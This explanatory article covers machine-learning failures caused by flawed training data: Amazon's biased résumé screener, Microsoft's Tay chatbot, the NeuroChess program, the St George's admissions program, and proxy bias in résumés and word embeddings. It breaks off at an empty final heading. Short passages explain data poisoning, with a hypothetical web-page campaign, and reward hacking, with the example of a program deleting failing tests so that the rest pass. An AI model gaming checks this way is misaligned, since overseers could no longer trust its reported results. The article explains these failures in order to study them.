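# AI failures from flawed data and imitation: biased hiring tools, toxic chatbots and chess programs that gave away pieces

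## How a learned system gets its behaviour from examples

Machine learning is a way of making a computer program without writing down its rules. Engineers collect examples of a task, choose a general-purpose mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and have a computer set those numbers so that the function's outputs match the examples. The method is useful when nobody can state the rules, as with recognising a cat in a photograph. Its weakness is that errors in the examples also go into the program. Three failures, in hiring, online chat and chess, are often used to illustrate this weakness.

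From 2014 a team at Amazon built programs that scored job applicants from one to five stars, using résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the programs did not treat the sexes alike. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's". *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is the source of this account and is based on five anonymous sources who knew the project. Amazon declined to comment on the technical problems and said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The report is specific but contains no data or documents that an outsider could check.

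In March 2016 Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter for Americans aged 18 to 24, expecting it to improve as more people talked to it. Within a day Tay was posting racist messages, and the company took it offline. Microsoft's short public apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction*, blames "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that exploited a vulnerability. It does not describe the vulnerability, so although it is good evidence that the episode happened, it provides very little evidence about how.

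The chess story is older and has weaker evidence behind it. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, writes in *Deep Thinking* (2017) that an experimental program trained on grandmasters' games gave up its queen for next to nothing. Kasparov did not write the program, and the story is an anecdote in a book for general readers. Thrun's paper *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* documents a closely related failure in NeuroChess, a program from the mid-1990s. In one game, NeuroChess brought its queen to the middle of the board within three moves and later sacrificed a knight "for no apparent reason". This is the least famous of the failures but the best documented, because Thrun built the program, printed the whole game and offered an explanation for the queen moves.

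### Training, step by step

Most of what follows concerns supervised learning, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the prevalent method for constructing predictors from data. Each example pairs an instance, such as a résumé, a photograph or a chess position, with a *label*, the recorded answer that the system should reproduce, such as "hired" or "cat". Together, the examples are the *training data*. The model is a function that takes an instance and returns a prediction, which depends on adjustable numbers called *weights*. A *loss function* measures how badly a prediction misses the label. The simplest one gives 0 for a match and 1 for a miss.

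Training is a search for the weights that make the average loss over the examples as small as possible:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{loss}\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $x_i$ is the $i$-th instance and $y_i$ is its label. The model with weights $w$ is $f_w$, so $f_w(x_i)$ is its prediction for that instance. Summing the losses over all the examples and dividing by $n$ gives the average loss, and "min" with $w$ beneath it means choosing the weights that make this average lowest. This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. It applies to large modern systems as well as small old ones. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes supervised deep learning as the same minimisation carried out over neural networks.

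A computer usually adjusts a model's weights in small steps. It picks an example, compares the prediction with the label, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that example, and picks another. The perceptron, an algorithm that newspapers reported on in 1958, is simple enough to follow by hand. It scores an instance by adding up the weights of the features the instance has. Labels are +1 or −1, and the score should be at least 1 for positive examples and at most −1 for negative ones. The algorithm adds 1 to the weight of each feature present when a positive example scores below 1, and subtracts 1 from each when a negative example scores above −1.

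An invented résumé screener has two features, the words "Java" and "women's", and two training examples. One résumé contains only "Java" and is labelled +1, for hired. The other contains both words and is labelled −1, for rejected. Both weights start at 0. The hired résumé scores 0, which is too low, so the weight of "Java" rises to 1. The rejected résumé now scores 1, which is too high, so both weights fall by 1, to 0 and −1. The algorithm keeps alternating between the two résumés and, after five corrections in all, reaches weights of +1 for "Java" and −2 for "women's". Both résumés now score correctly, so it stops.

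The word got a negative weight because it was the only difference in the data between the rejected applicant's résumé and the hired applicant's, not because anyone wrote a rule about women. The calculation would have been the same whether the recruiter rejected the second applicant for weak experience or for her sex.

### What a low average error establishes

A designer cares about new cases, so the relevant measure is the average loss over the whole population from which the training examples came. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that nobody can compute this average because nobody knows the probability distribution behind the data, so the average over the sample has to stand in for it. The difference between the two averages is the generalisation gap. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that a model that always outputs 0 has a negligible gap but is almost always useless,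 so a good predictor needs a small error on the examples as well as a small gap.

The two averages will be close for any fixed predictor if the sample is large enough and the examples are independent draws from the same population as the future cases. This reasoning alone doesn't cover a very flexible model chosen because it fits the sample, since such a model might have memorised the answers. The textbook notes that the sampling assumption often fails in practice. People whom a pollster picks at random may be unreachable or decline to answer, and populations change over time. A difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it meets in use is called *distribution shift*. This happens to a résumé screener fitted to one decade's applicants when graduates of a new kind of degree begin to apply.

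With a large sample, a small error and no shift, the system usually gives cases like those in the data the label that the original process would have given. That label may not be what anyone wanted. In the formula, $y_i$ is the recorded answer, so a lower loss means closer agreement with the record, including where the record is wrong. The formula does not include the *target*, which is what the designers actually want predicted or done. More data from the same source does not add the target, and training on ten times as many biased decisions produces a more exact copy of the bias.

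The loss is usually a substitute for the number of mistakes. Minimising that number directly is computationally intractable in general, even for simple linear models, so engineers minimise a smoother quantity and hope that mistakes fall with it. This often works, and engineers can test it by counting mistakes on new labelled cases. But the count can't reveal a difference between the labels and the intended target, because the new cases have the same kind of label.

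### Three gaps between the examples and what the designers want

A learning system's *specification* is everything that defines what it should do: the label or reward, the choice of data and the tests it must pass. A résumé screener, for example, might use "hired" as the label and ten years of applications as the data, and have to reach a minimum accuracy before anyone uses it. The failures arise where the label differs from the intended target, where outsiders can influence the data, and where experts acted for reasons that the data do not record.

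An employer has no direct record of who is a good employee, only measurements that somebody chose, such as hiring decisions, performance reviews and sales figures. Each can be systematically wrong. If managers underrate women, a model that accurately predicts the managers' ratings will underrate women too. This is the usual explanation of the Amazon tool, and it is plausible, but Dastin reports only that the models looked for patterns in past résumés, not which label the engineers used. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data does not solve the problem, because other features can be *proxies* for sex, meaning that they carry information about it. The name of a women's college on a résumé, for instance, reveals the applicant's sex.

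Outsiders can influence what a system learns when its examples come from the public. Some systems use *online learning*, which means they keep updating from users' input while in service, as when a shop's recommendations change with each day's clicks. Someone who knows this can attempt *data poisoning*, which means deliberately placing examples in the training data to change what the system learns. For example, a person might publish hundreds of web pages that pair a politician's name with an insult, expecting a company to collect them for training. The formula gives a planted example the same weight as an honest one. Tay looks like a case of data poisoning, since Microsoft wrote in a post that it expected the bot to learn from increased interaction. But Microsoft did not make clear in the post whether the attackers changed what Tay had learned or found a way to make it repeat their words.

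Language models, the systems behind current chatbots, learn from strangers' text on a much larger scale. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. From many passages about France, for example, it learns that "Paris" is a likely continuation of "the capital of France is". The training formula still applies, with the text so far as $x_i$ and the next piece as $y_i$. Every sentence in the corpus therefore supplies labels, whether it is abusive or polite. *Fine-tuning* trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A bank might fine-tune a model on a few thousand answers by its own support staff. The bank knows who wrote those answers, which it cannot know for the text in the corpus.

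Of the three gaps, the absence of experts' reasons is the hardest to notice, because the examples themselves may be excellent. In *imitation learning*, engineers train a system to choose the action that an expert chose in the same situation. A car, for example, learns to steer as a human driver did on the same stretch of road. The recording includes the action and some description of the situation, but often not the reason the action was right.

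The queen moves of NeuroChess show how a learner can be misled when its examples leave out why an action worked. The program did not copy moves, so this was not strictly imitation learning. It learned an *evaluation function*, which gives a position a number for how good it is, from the results of games, and it drew heavily on grandmasters' games for its training positions. Thrun explained that when a grandmaster moves the queen to the centre, the queen is usually safe there, and in the database a central queen goes together with winning. NeuroChess therefore learned to rate a central queen as good in itself. The queen's safety acts as a *confounder*, an unrecorded cause of both an action and its outcome, which makes the action look better or worse than it is. A full description of the board would show whether the queen is safe, but NeuroChess worked from a list of hand-designed features,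 which Thrun called incomplete.

Sacrifices add a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when cases enter the data for reasons linked to their outcome. A grandmaster who sees that giving up the queen would lose does not play the move, so the bad sacrifice never reaches the database. *Deep Thinking* gives much the same explanation for the queen-sacrificing program it describes. *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (2021) examined the 16 known queen sacrifices of Anatoly Karpov, another former world champion, and found the moves optimal more than 90 per cent of the time. Sixteen sacrifices by one player cannot represent all grandmasters, and the paper itself mentions Mikhail Tal as famous for unsound ones. Still, a program that learned from games like Karpov's would have almost no examples of a queen given up for nothing.

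### How these failures differ from reward hacking

Lists of these failures often include a different kind, *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well on the stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. It occurs in systems that learn by trial and error from a numerical score, the reward, instead of from labelled examples. A program rewarded for making a set of software tests pass might delete the tests that fail. It would learn to do this by trying many actions and keeping one that scored well, without having seen an example of it.

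In the hiring and chess cases, the unwanted pattern came from what the data contained or left out. An auditor could in principle have found it before training began, by comparing how often past recruiters chose men and women of similar experience, or by counting the losing queen sacrifices in the database. The same audit would not reveal the fault behind the deleted tests, which lies in the scoring rule and appears only once a system starts to search for high scores.

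NeuroChess shows the difference between reward hacking and learning from misleading data. Its measure of success was sound, since it learned from wins, losses and draws, which are exactly what a chess player should care about. But its data misled it into bad openings, including early queen moves. These often kept it from winning, whereas a reward hacker would have found an illegitimate way to win.

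The distinction is less clear for a résumé screener. A model that matches past hiring decisions by penalising the word "women's" is also, in a loose sense, scoring well on the stated measure without finding good employees, and some writers would call that hacking. Using "hacking" more narrowly is more helpful for deciding what to repair. If the behaviour imitates something in the examples, developers can look for the cause in the data and the label. Better examples of good work may not close a loophole that the system found by searching for a high score.

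## Training on past hiring decisions: Amazon's résumé screener

The team behind Amazon's tool worked at the company's engineering centre in Edinburgh and grew to about a dozen people. According to Dastin, they wanted software that could crawl the web for candidates worth recruiting. Amazon was about to hire on a very large scale, and its headcount more than tripled between June 2015 and the report's publication in October 2018, to 575,700. One of the five sources said the company wanted an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the best five candidates, whom Amazon would hire.

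The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught each one to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were biased against women. The models marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges, which the sources did not name. They gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants listed. One source said they favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". The engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms they had found, but other words could still have worked as proxies for sex. By early 2017 Amazon had disbanded the team.

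Retellings usually mention only the bias. Goodman (2018), in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, says that Amazon gave up on the tool after a year because the bias persisted. But Dastin's sources said the project ended about two years later than that, and they described another serious fault. The models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and Amazon shut the project down when the results were almost random. The bias may therefore not have been the reason Amazon ended it.

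A score can be nearly random and still be biased. If the weights on most of the 50,000 terms reflect chance patterns in the data, the score will poorly predict who can do the job. But a consistent penalty on one word will lower the score of every résumé that contains it.

It is also unclear how much the tool affected real applicants. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The two accounts are compatible if "evaluate" means deciding on an application and the recruiters were only looking for people to contact, but the company did not elaborate. An early version of Dastin's story lacks Amazon's statement and reports only that the company declined to comment on the engine.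 Nobody has published the size of the penalty, the number of models that had it, or any evidence that a particular woman lost a job because of it.

### What was the label?

The largest gap in the account is the label used to train the models. The engineers may have trained them to predict which applicants Amazon had hired, or to recognise résumés like those the company had received, which came mostly from men. These two designs would fail for different reasons.

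Suppose a firm receives applications from 400 qualified men and 100 equally qualified women, and its recruiters hire 160 of the men and 20 of the women. If a model is trained to predict who was hired, using data that reveal the applicants' sex, it will give each man a score of 0.40 (160/400) and each woman 0.20 (20/100). The gap comes from the recruiters' decisions, not the shortage of women. If they had hired 40 of the women, both scores would be 0.40, even though men would still outnumber women by four to one.

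A model trained on resemblance gives a high score to a résumé whose words are common in the pile, and it doesn't use a record of who was hired. If only 30 of the 500 résumés contain the word "women's", that word lowers a résumé's score. The penalty would be the same if the recruiters had been fair, because the model doesn't use their decisions. Goodman assumes a variant of this design, in which the software looked for résumés like those of Amazon's existing engineers. In the invented firm, women are 20 of the 180 people hired, or 11 per cent. With fair recruiters they would be 40 of 200, or 20 per cent, and a woman's résumé would still look unusual.

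The published details don't show which design Amazon used. Their emphasis on a mostly male pile of résumés fits resemblance better, since a shortage of women does not by itself lower their scores under a hired-or-not label. The recommendations of unqualified people also fit resemblance better, because a pile of applications includes many from people who could not do the job. The low weight on common programming skills fits a hired-or-not label, since a skill that nearly everyone lists cannot separate the hired from the rejected, but many text-matching methods also discount common words. A hired-or-not model could also produce near-random results if there were too little data for one job in one city to set 50,000 weights reliably.

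The two models need different repairs. Adding 300 more women to the invented data would make the number of women equal to the number of men and remove most of the penalty from the model trained on resemblance. It would not help the model trained on who was hired if recruiters had hired 60 of the 300, because the women's hiring rate would still be 0.20.

### Why the biased model counts as accurate

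An engineer who checks the hired-or-not model against the firm's hiring record will find nothing wrong with it, because it correctly predicts that the firm will hire 40 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women.

The training procedure also prefers this model to a fair one. A common loss for predictions of this kind is the squared error, the square of the difference between the prediction and the label, where 1 stands for hired and 0 for not hired. For the women, the average loss with a score of 0.20 is

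$$\frac{20\,(1-0.20)^2+80\,(0-0.20)^2}{100}=0.16$$

With the men's score of 0.40, it is

$$\frac{20\,(1-0.40)^2+80\,(0-0.40)^2}{100}=0.20$$

Treating the women like the equally qualified men therefore counts as a mistake, and training removes it. The women are equally qualified in the example's description, but the data doesn't record this, so 80 qualified women who were rejected look the same as 80 women who could not do the job.

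Even an accurate model of biased decisions can produce a more lopsided shortlist than the decisions themselves. If the firm gives its 180 places to the applicants with the highest scores, all 180 go to men, because every man scores 0.40 and every woman 0.20. The recruiters had given 20 places to women. They favored men on average but made exceptions, while a ranking applies the average penalty to every woman. Real models use many features, so some women would outscore some men and the result would be less extreme, but it could still favor men more than the recruiters did.

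### St George's Hospital Medical School

More than thirty years before Amazon's project, St George's, a London medical school, deliberately automated its selectors' choices. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing which applicants to interview, and the school hoped it would also remove inconsistencies between selectors. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), Franglen analysed how staff made their choices and modified the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

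The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from an applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. The school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or racial origin.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across the program in use in late 1986. In *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020), he recalls asking the administrator at the keyboard to enter an applicant as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19. When the administrator changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37. Higher scores were worse, so a 19 would get an interview and a 37 would not. Collier was recalling a single applicant 34 years later, and changing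 both entries together could not separate the effect of race from that of sex. The administrator told him that the program weighed race much more heavily than sex.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. In February 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. In a written answer in UK Parliament's *St. George's Medical School*, a minister said that the school accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its admissions procedures. The school offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

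Later accounts often treat St George's as an early failure of machine learning. Eticas Foundation's *St. George's Hospital Medical School racial and sexual discrimination*, for example, says the school trained the program on a sample of past screenings. Lowry and Macpherson's account from the time suggests instead that a person studied the selectors, wrote the rules and kept adjusting the program until it matched their decisions. They do not say how Franglen set the weights, so he may have used a statistical method for some of them, but nothing in their account shows a program learning from examples by itself.

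Whether the rules were set by hand or learned from data made no difference to the people refused interviews, because both methods are designed to match past selectors' decisions. Franglen did by hand roughly what a training algorithm does when it compares a prediction with a label and adjusts the weights. But the fault is easier to find in rules set by hand. The St George's program had explicit entries for sex and race, which an administrator could change on the screen, whereas a model with 50,000 terms may spread a penalty over many words that nobody has thought to check.

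Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected existing bias rather than introducing new bias. The correlation only partly supports this, because a program can agree closely with a panel over 2,000 applicants and still be somewhat harsher or milder towards a small group of them. The correlation does show that the program would have passed any test that used the panel's decisions as the right answers. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before its formal adoption and saw nothing wrong.

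### Outcomes are missing for the people turned away

A firm that distrusts its recruiters' past decisions could use job performance as the label instead. But those decisions also determine which applicants have a recorded outcome, a difficulty that economists and computer scientists call the *selective labels* problem. The firm can see how well its employees perform, but not how well the applicants it rejected would have performed.

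In the invented firm, 180 people have a performance record and 320 do not. Suppose 120 of the 160 men hired (75 per cent) turn out to be good at the job, as do 18 of the 20 women (90 per cent). The women's rate is higher, perhaps because the recruiters demanded more of them. Neither figure gives the rate among all the applicants, so a model trained only on the people hired may be wrong about people like those the firm turned away.

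Filling the gaps with assumptions can reverse the result. If the firm records every rejected applicant as a failure, its data will show a success rate of 0.30 for men (120 of 400) and 0.18 for women (18 of 100). A model trained on these labels will rank men above women, although the women the firm hired did better than the men it hired.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, describe both shortcuts as common among screening tools. One is to predict the recruiter's decision to interview, as Franglen's program did. The other is to predict who will be hired, while treating everyone who was not interviewed as someone the firm would not have hired. They reject both because each confuses a recruiter's decision with the quality of that decision. Goodman's description of tools that look for people like current employees suggests the same confusion is widespread, but most vendors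 do not publish how their products work.

### A comparison on 88,666 applications

Li and colleagues studied records of 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large American company. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on the résumé alone, and about 10 per cent of the interviews that followed led to a hire. The economists asked what would have happened if a model had chosen whom to interview.

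The researchers trained a supervised model on the 2,617 people interviewed in 2016 and 2017. The label was whether the company hired the person after the interview, so the training data excluded applicants whose outcome was unknown. Given one interviewee who was hired and one who was not, the model ranked the hired one higher 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The researchers then applied the model to the 39,947 applications from 2018 onwards, adding new outcomes to its training data after every 100 applicants.

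Their other model began with the same predictions but added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score}(x)=\hat{p}(x)+\alpha\,B(x)$$

Here $x$ is the information about an applicant and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the estimated chance that the company would hire that person after an interview. $B(x)$ measures how unusual the applicant is compared with those already in the training data, and $\alpha$, which the researchers set at 1.96, is the weight given to it. Suppose one applicant has an estimated chance of 0.30 and a weighted bonus $\alpha B(x)$ of 0.05, while another has 0.25 and 0.12. The supervised model would interview the first applicant, but the exploration model would interview the second, whose total is 0.37 against 0.35, and would learn more from the result.

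| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

The supervised model would have more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees but raised the share of women. Training on a company's past hires therefore does not always harm women, and the effect depends on that company's hiring record. At this company, women were 33 per cent of applicants and 34 per cent of hires, so there was no obvious shortfall for a model to copy. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13 per cent of applications but under 5 per cent of hires. It is unclear from the data how much of that difference came from unfair interviewers.

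The models' hiring rates are estimates because many of the people they chose were never interviewed. For those people, Li and colleagues used the outcomes of similar applicants who were. This works only if recruiters were not rejecting weak candidates on grounds missing from the data. The researchers could check this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If screeners could spot weak candidates, the people who got past a strict one should have done better in interviews, but they did no better than those who got past a lenient one.

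A further comparison used only people who had been interviewed, so it needed no such estimates. The economists built a model of the recruiters' preferences and looked at cases where it disagreed with the supervised model. The company hired 17 to 20 per cent of the candidates whom the supervised model rated higher, and 5 to 8 per cent of those whom the model of the recruiters rated higher. The recruiters' screening at this company appears to have been very poor, which made it easy to improve on.

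All these results relied on the company's own judgement of whom to hire. If its interviewers undervalued some group, the models learned from those decisions and the evaluation counted them as correct. Performance ratings might have helped, but only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had one. In that small, unrepresentative group, people whom the recruiters' preferences favoured were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating.

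Li and colleagues also tried other ways of selecting interviewees. When they withheld race, ethnicity and sex from the exploration model, the Black and Hispanic share of its interviewees fell from 24 to 14 per cent, still above the recruiters' share. When they made the supervised model's choices match the make-up of the applicant pool, the estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 per cent. They blame the rigidity of the quota, which in effect required the model to choose one Black or Hispanic applicant in each round of 100, however strong or weak that round's applicants were.

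A simulation shows how selective labels can keep a model's estimates out of date. The economists altered the data so that Black applicants became steadily more likely to succeed during 2018. The exploration model raised its estimates quickly because it was already selecting some of them for interviews. The supervised model took much longer because it rarely selected Black applicants, so it had few results that could correct its estimates. An employer using the supervised model could keep missing good candidates even if every outcome it recorded matched the model's predictions.

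The company has not tried the exploration model in live hiring, and one employer's records from professional services may not represent other kinds of work. In this historical test, the model could learn only from applicants the recruiters had also interviewed. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it got results for only those five. A company using the model in live hiring would get results for all 50, but would also have to pay to interview people who might be unsuitable.

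### The comparison with human selectors

The recruiters and admissions staff were biased before anyone built a model, so comparing the model with an ideal selector is unfair. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect if the law requires their makers to keep the program and its data open to inspection. A person who rejects an applicant may not know or admit the real reason, but an inspector can run a program twice on the same application, changing one detail, to see whether that detail affects the result.

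St George's supports this argument well. Collier got 19 and 37 for the same applicant in a few minutes at a keyboard, but no member of the selection panel could have reconsidered an application while forgetting that they had seen it before. Amazon's engineers found the penalty on "women's" within about a year of starting work. Both discoveries would have been harder with a room full of recruiters, and there is plenty of evidence that recruiters need checking. Li and colleagues cite a large experiment with job applications by Kline and colleagues, which found discrimination against Black applicants across a range of firms and industries. They also cite a study in which recruiters for software jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé.

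An applicant whom one recruiter rejects unfairly may do better with another, but a model gives the same answer wherever employers use it. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 report that 60 per cent of Fortune 100 firms, the largest American companies by revenue, work with one hiring analytics company, HireVue. They don't necessarily all use the same model for the same purpose. Small employers that advertise on LinkedIn or ZipRecruiter also get machine-learned recommendations, without having chosen to buy a screening tool. The program at St George's was meant to remove inconsistencies between selectors, and it replaced any disagreement on the panel with a single score.

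Only people with access to a program can test it. Goodman points out that hiring software is usually proprietary, so outsiders cannot verify a vendor's claim that its product is less biased than people are. Rejected applicants are in an even worse position, because they can seldom identify the practice that kept them from getting an interview. Amazon's applicants could not have run Collier's test, and the public learned of the penalty only because people who knew the project talked to a reporter three years after Amazon had noticed the penalty.

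Access was not enough at St George's either. Lowry and Macpherson report that many staff did not know what the program contained, and that those who did failed to report the bias. Collier, however, says that William Evans, the junior administrator who later showed him the two scores, raised the problem with his manager in 1984 and was told to keep it confidential. The school went on using the program for two more years.

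## Why removing gendered words does not remove the bias

The word "women's" obviously indicates an applicant's sex, so Amazon's engineers knew to edit it out. The verbs "executed" and "captured", which one of Dastin's sources said the tool favoured, are harder to spot because neither refers to sex. Both can still act as proxies for sex, even though plenty of women use them.

In the invented firm, recruiters hired 160 of 400 qualified men (0.40) and 20 of 100 equally qualified women (0.20). Suppose 60 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women use a certain verb. The verb is unrelated to skill, and the recruiters ignored it. An engineer deletes everything else that could reveal an applicant's sex and trains a model on the hiring record.

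| | Men | Women | Hired | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the verb | 240 | 20 | 96 + 4 = 100 | 100/260 = 0.385 |
| Do not use it | 160 | 80 | 64 + 16 = 80 | 80/240 = 0.333 |

The verb raises an applicant's score because the people who use it are mostly men, whom the recruiters preferred. Since only sex affected the recruiters' choices in this example, the score depends entirely on how likely the words make it that the applicant is a man:

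$$\text{score}=0.20+0.20\times P(\text{man}\mid\text{words})$$

Here $P(\text{man}\mid\text{words})$ is the proportion of men among applicants who used the same words. It is 240/260, or 92 per cent, for applicants who used the verb and 160/240, or 67 per cent, for everyone else.

Across all applicants, men now score 0.364 on average and women 0.344. The gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.02, but even a small gap can matter a great deal in a ranking. If the firm gives its 180 places to the top scorers and breaks ties at random, every place goes to someone who used the verb, and women get about 14. The biased recruiters had given them 20, and a lottery among all applicants would give them 36.

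Several weak proxies together reveal much more than one does. Suppose the résumés contain ten such verbs, each used by 60 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and that within each sex the use of one verb is independent of the use of another. Before anyone reads a résumé, the odds that its author is a man are 4 to 1. Each verb present multiplies the odds by 3 (0.60/0.20), and each verb missing halves them (0.40/0.80). For a man who uses six of the verbs, the average for men, the odds rise to about 182 to 1 and the score is 0.40. For a woman who uses two, the average for women, the odds fall to about 0.14 to 1 and the score is 0.22. Across all applicants the gap is back to 0.14, and on average less than one of the 180 places goes to a woman.

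The model learns this calculation in training, without an engineer programming it. Each verb gets a small positive weight because applicants who used it were hired more often, and the sum of ten such weights separates most of the men from most of the women. Real words appear together more often than these do. Someone who mentions football, for example, is also likely to mention a team. A real model would therefore need more than ten terms, and Amazon's models had about 50,000.

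### How much a résumé reveals

Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much résumés reveal about an applicant's sex. They used 709,000 résumés from applicants to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender. Men and women often have different jobs, which would make their résumés too easy to tell apart, so the researchers paired each man with a woman who had the same degree level and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of his. They then trained classifiers to distinguish the men's résumés from the women's.

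The researchers measured the chance that a classifier, given one man's résumé and one woman's, could tell which was which. Guessing would score 0.5. A simple model that looked only at which words appeared scored 0.85 on the full text and 0.78 after the researchers deleted names, email addresses and web links. Deleting words such as "salesman" and "waitress" lowered the score to 0.75, and deleting hobbies as well made no further difference. BigBird, a neural network that also uses context, scored 0.82 on the same stripped résumés. The words that helped it most included "forklift" and "aggressively" for men, and "ballet", "collaboratively" and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, for women.

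The researchers then deleted words, starting with those that most revealed gender. After they removed 40,000, BigBird's score for predicting gender fell to 0.54, close to guessing. But a second model, trained to predict which applicants got a callback, also became less accurate. Parasurama and Sedoc estimate that they could lower BigBird's score to about 0.7 before callback predictions suffered.

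Deletion probably works less well than these figures suggest. The researchers did not retrain BigBird after each round, and a new classifier trained on the remaining text might have found clues that the old one did not use. How much deletion harms the callback model is also unclear. The model's accuracy measures its agreement with the recruiters, so if they were biased, some of the drop in accuracy only meant that the model copied their bias less closely.

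### *Bias in Bios*

Proxies can do harm even when every label is correct. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations. Each began with a sentence such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". The researchers removed that sentence and trained models to predict the occupation from the rest. The labels were the stated occupations, so they did not depend on a recruiter's opinion.

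For each occupation, the researchers compared the share of women and the share of men whom a model classified correctly. With names and pronouns left in, a simple word-based model correctly identified 71 per cent of the male surgeons but only 54.5 per cent of the female ones. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data, but 11.6 per cent of those the model identified. A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would have found a group even more male than the profession. Across occupations, the fewer women there were, the worse the model tended to do on them compared with men.

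A likely reason is that some biographies could describe either a surgeon or another kind of physician. Any sign that the subject is a woman then tips the prediction away from surgeon, the more male-dominated occupation. This improves accuracy on average but makes errors more likely for women who are surgeons.

The researchers next deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs". The gaps narrowed and overall accuracy stayed about the same, so the deletion was worth doing in this case. But large gaps remained in some occupations. For the word-based model, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in an occupation fell only from 0.85 to 0.74. The team also trained classifiers to predict sex from the stripped biographies, using equal numbers of men and women from each occupation. These classifiers were right 65.5 to 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for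 guessing.

Some obvious clues remained because the words "women", "husband" and "mother" were not on the list of deletions. The neural network gave "women" more weight after the pronouns were removed. A longer list would have caught these three words, but so many ordinary words had some correlation with sex that De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it infeasible to delete them all. They compare the problem to orchestras that hold auditions behind a curtain but still have to put down a carpet, because the sound of a candidate's shoes would otherwise reveal her sex.

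Online biographies differ from job applications, and recognising a surgeon is easier than predicting who would be a good one. But the experiment shows that an employer could still have a problem with proxies for gender after replacing its biased hiring record with accurate labels.

### Word embeddings and the association test

The neural network in *Bias in Bios* used *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers, typically about 300. A computer learns the numbers from a large body of text, giving similar lists to words that appear near similar words. "Nurse" and "physician" are close together because both appear near words like "patient" and "hospital". Researchers usually measure closeness by treating two lists as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

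Embeddings let a model apply what it has learned about one word to similar words. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw this when they gave biographies with pronouns to a network they had trained without them. Although "she" had never appeared in its training examples, this network gave the word a large weight, larger than the network trained with pronouns did. Deleting a word from the hiring data therefore does not stop a model from giving it weight.

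*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced a test for such associations. The test uses two sets of target words, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, such as career and family words. For each name, it computes the average cosine similarity with the career words and subtracts the average with the family words. If "John" averages 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, its result is 0.10. The effect size is the mean result for the male names minus the mean for the female names, divided by the standard deviation over all the names.

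In an embedding trained on 840 billion words of web text, eight male names were much closer to words like "salary" and "office", and eight female names to words like "home" and "children". The effect size was 1.81, out of a maximum of 2. The test can mislead because it measures only how the two groups compare. Caliskan and colleagues also found that young people's names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than old people's names were, but *ML-EAT* (2024) reports that both sets of names were associated with pleasantness.

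The embedding contained accurate information as well as stereotypes. The closeness of an occupation's name to female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation in the United States. Most nurses are women, so text that reflects this fact will produce the association whether or not its writers are prejudiced. This makes it hard to remove the prejudice and keep the facts.

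### Attempts to remove gender from the numbers

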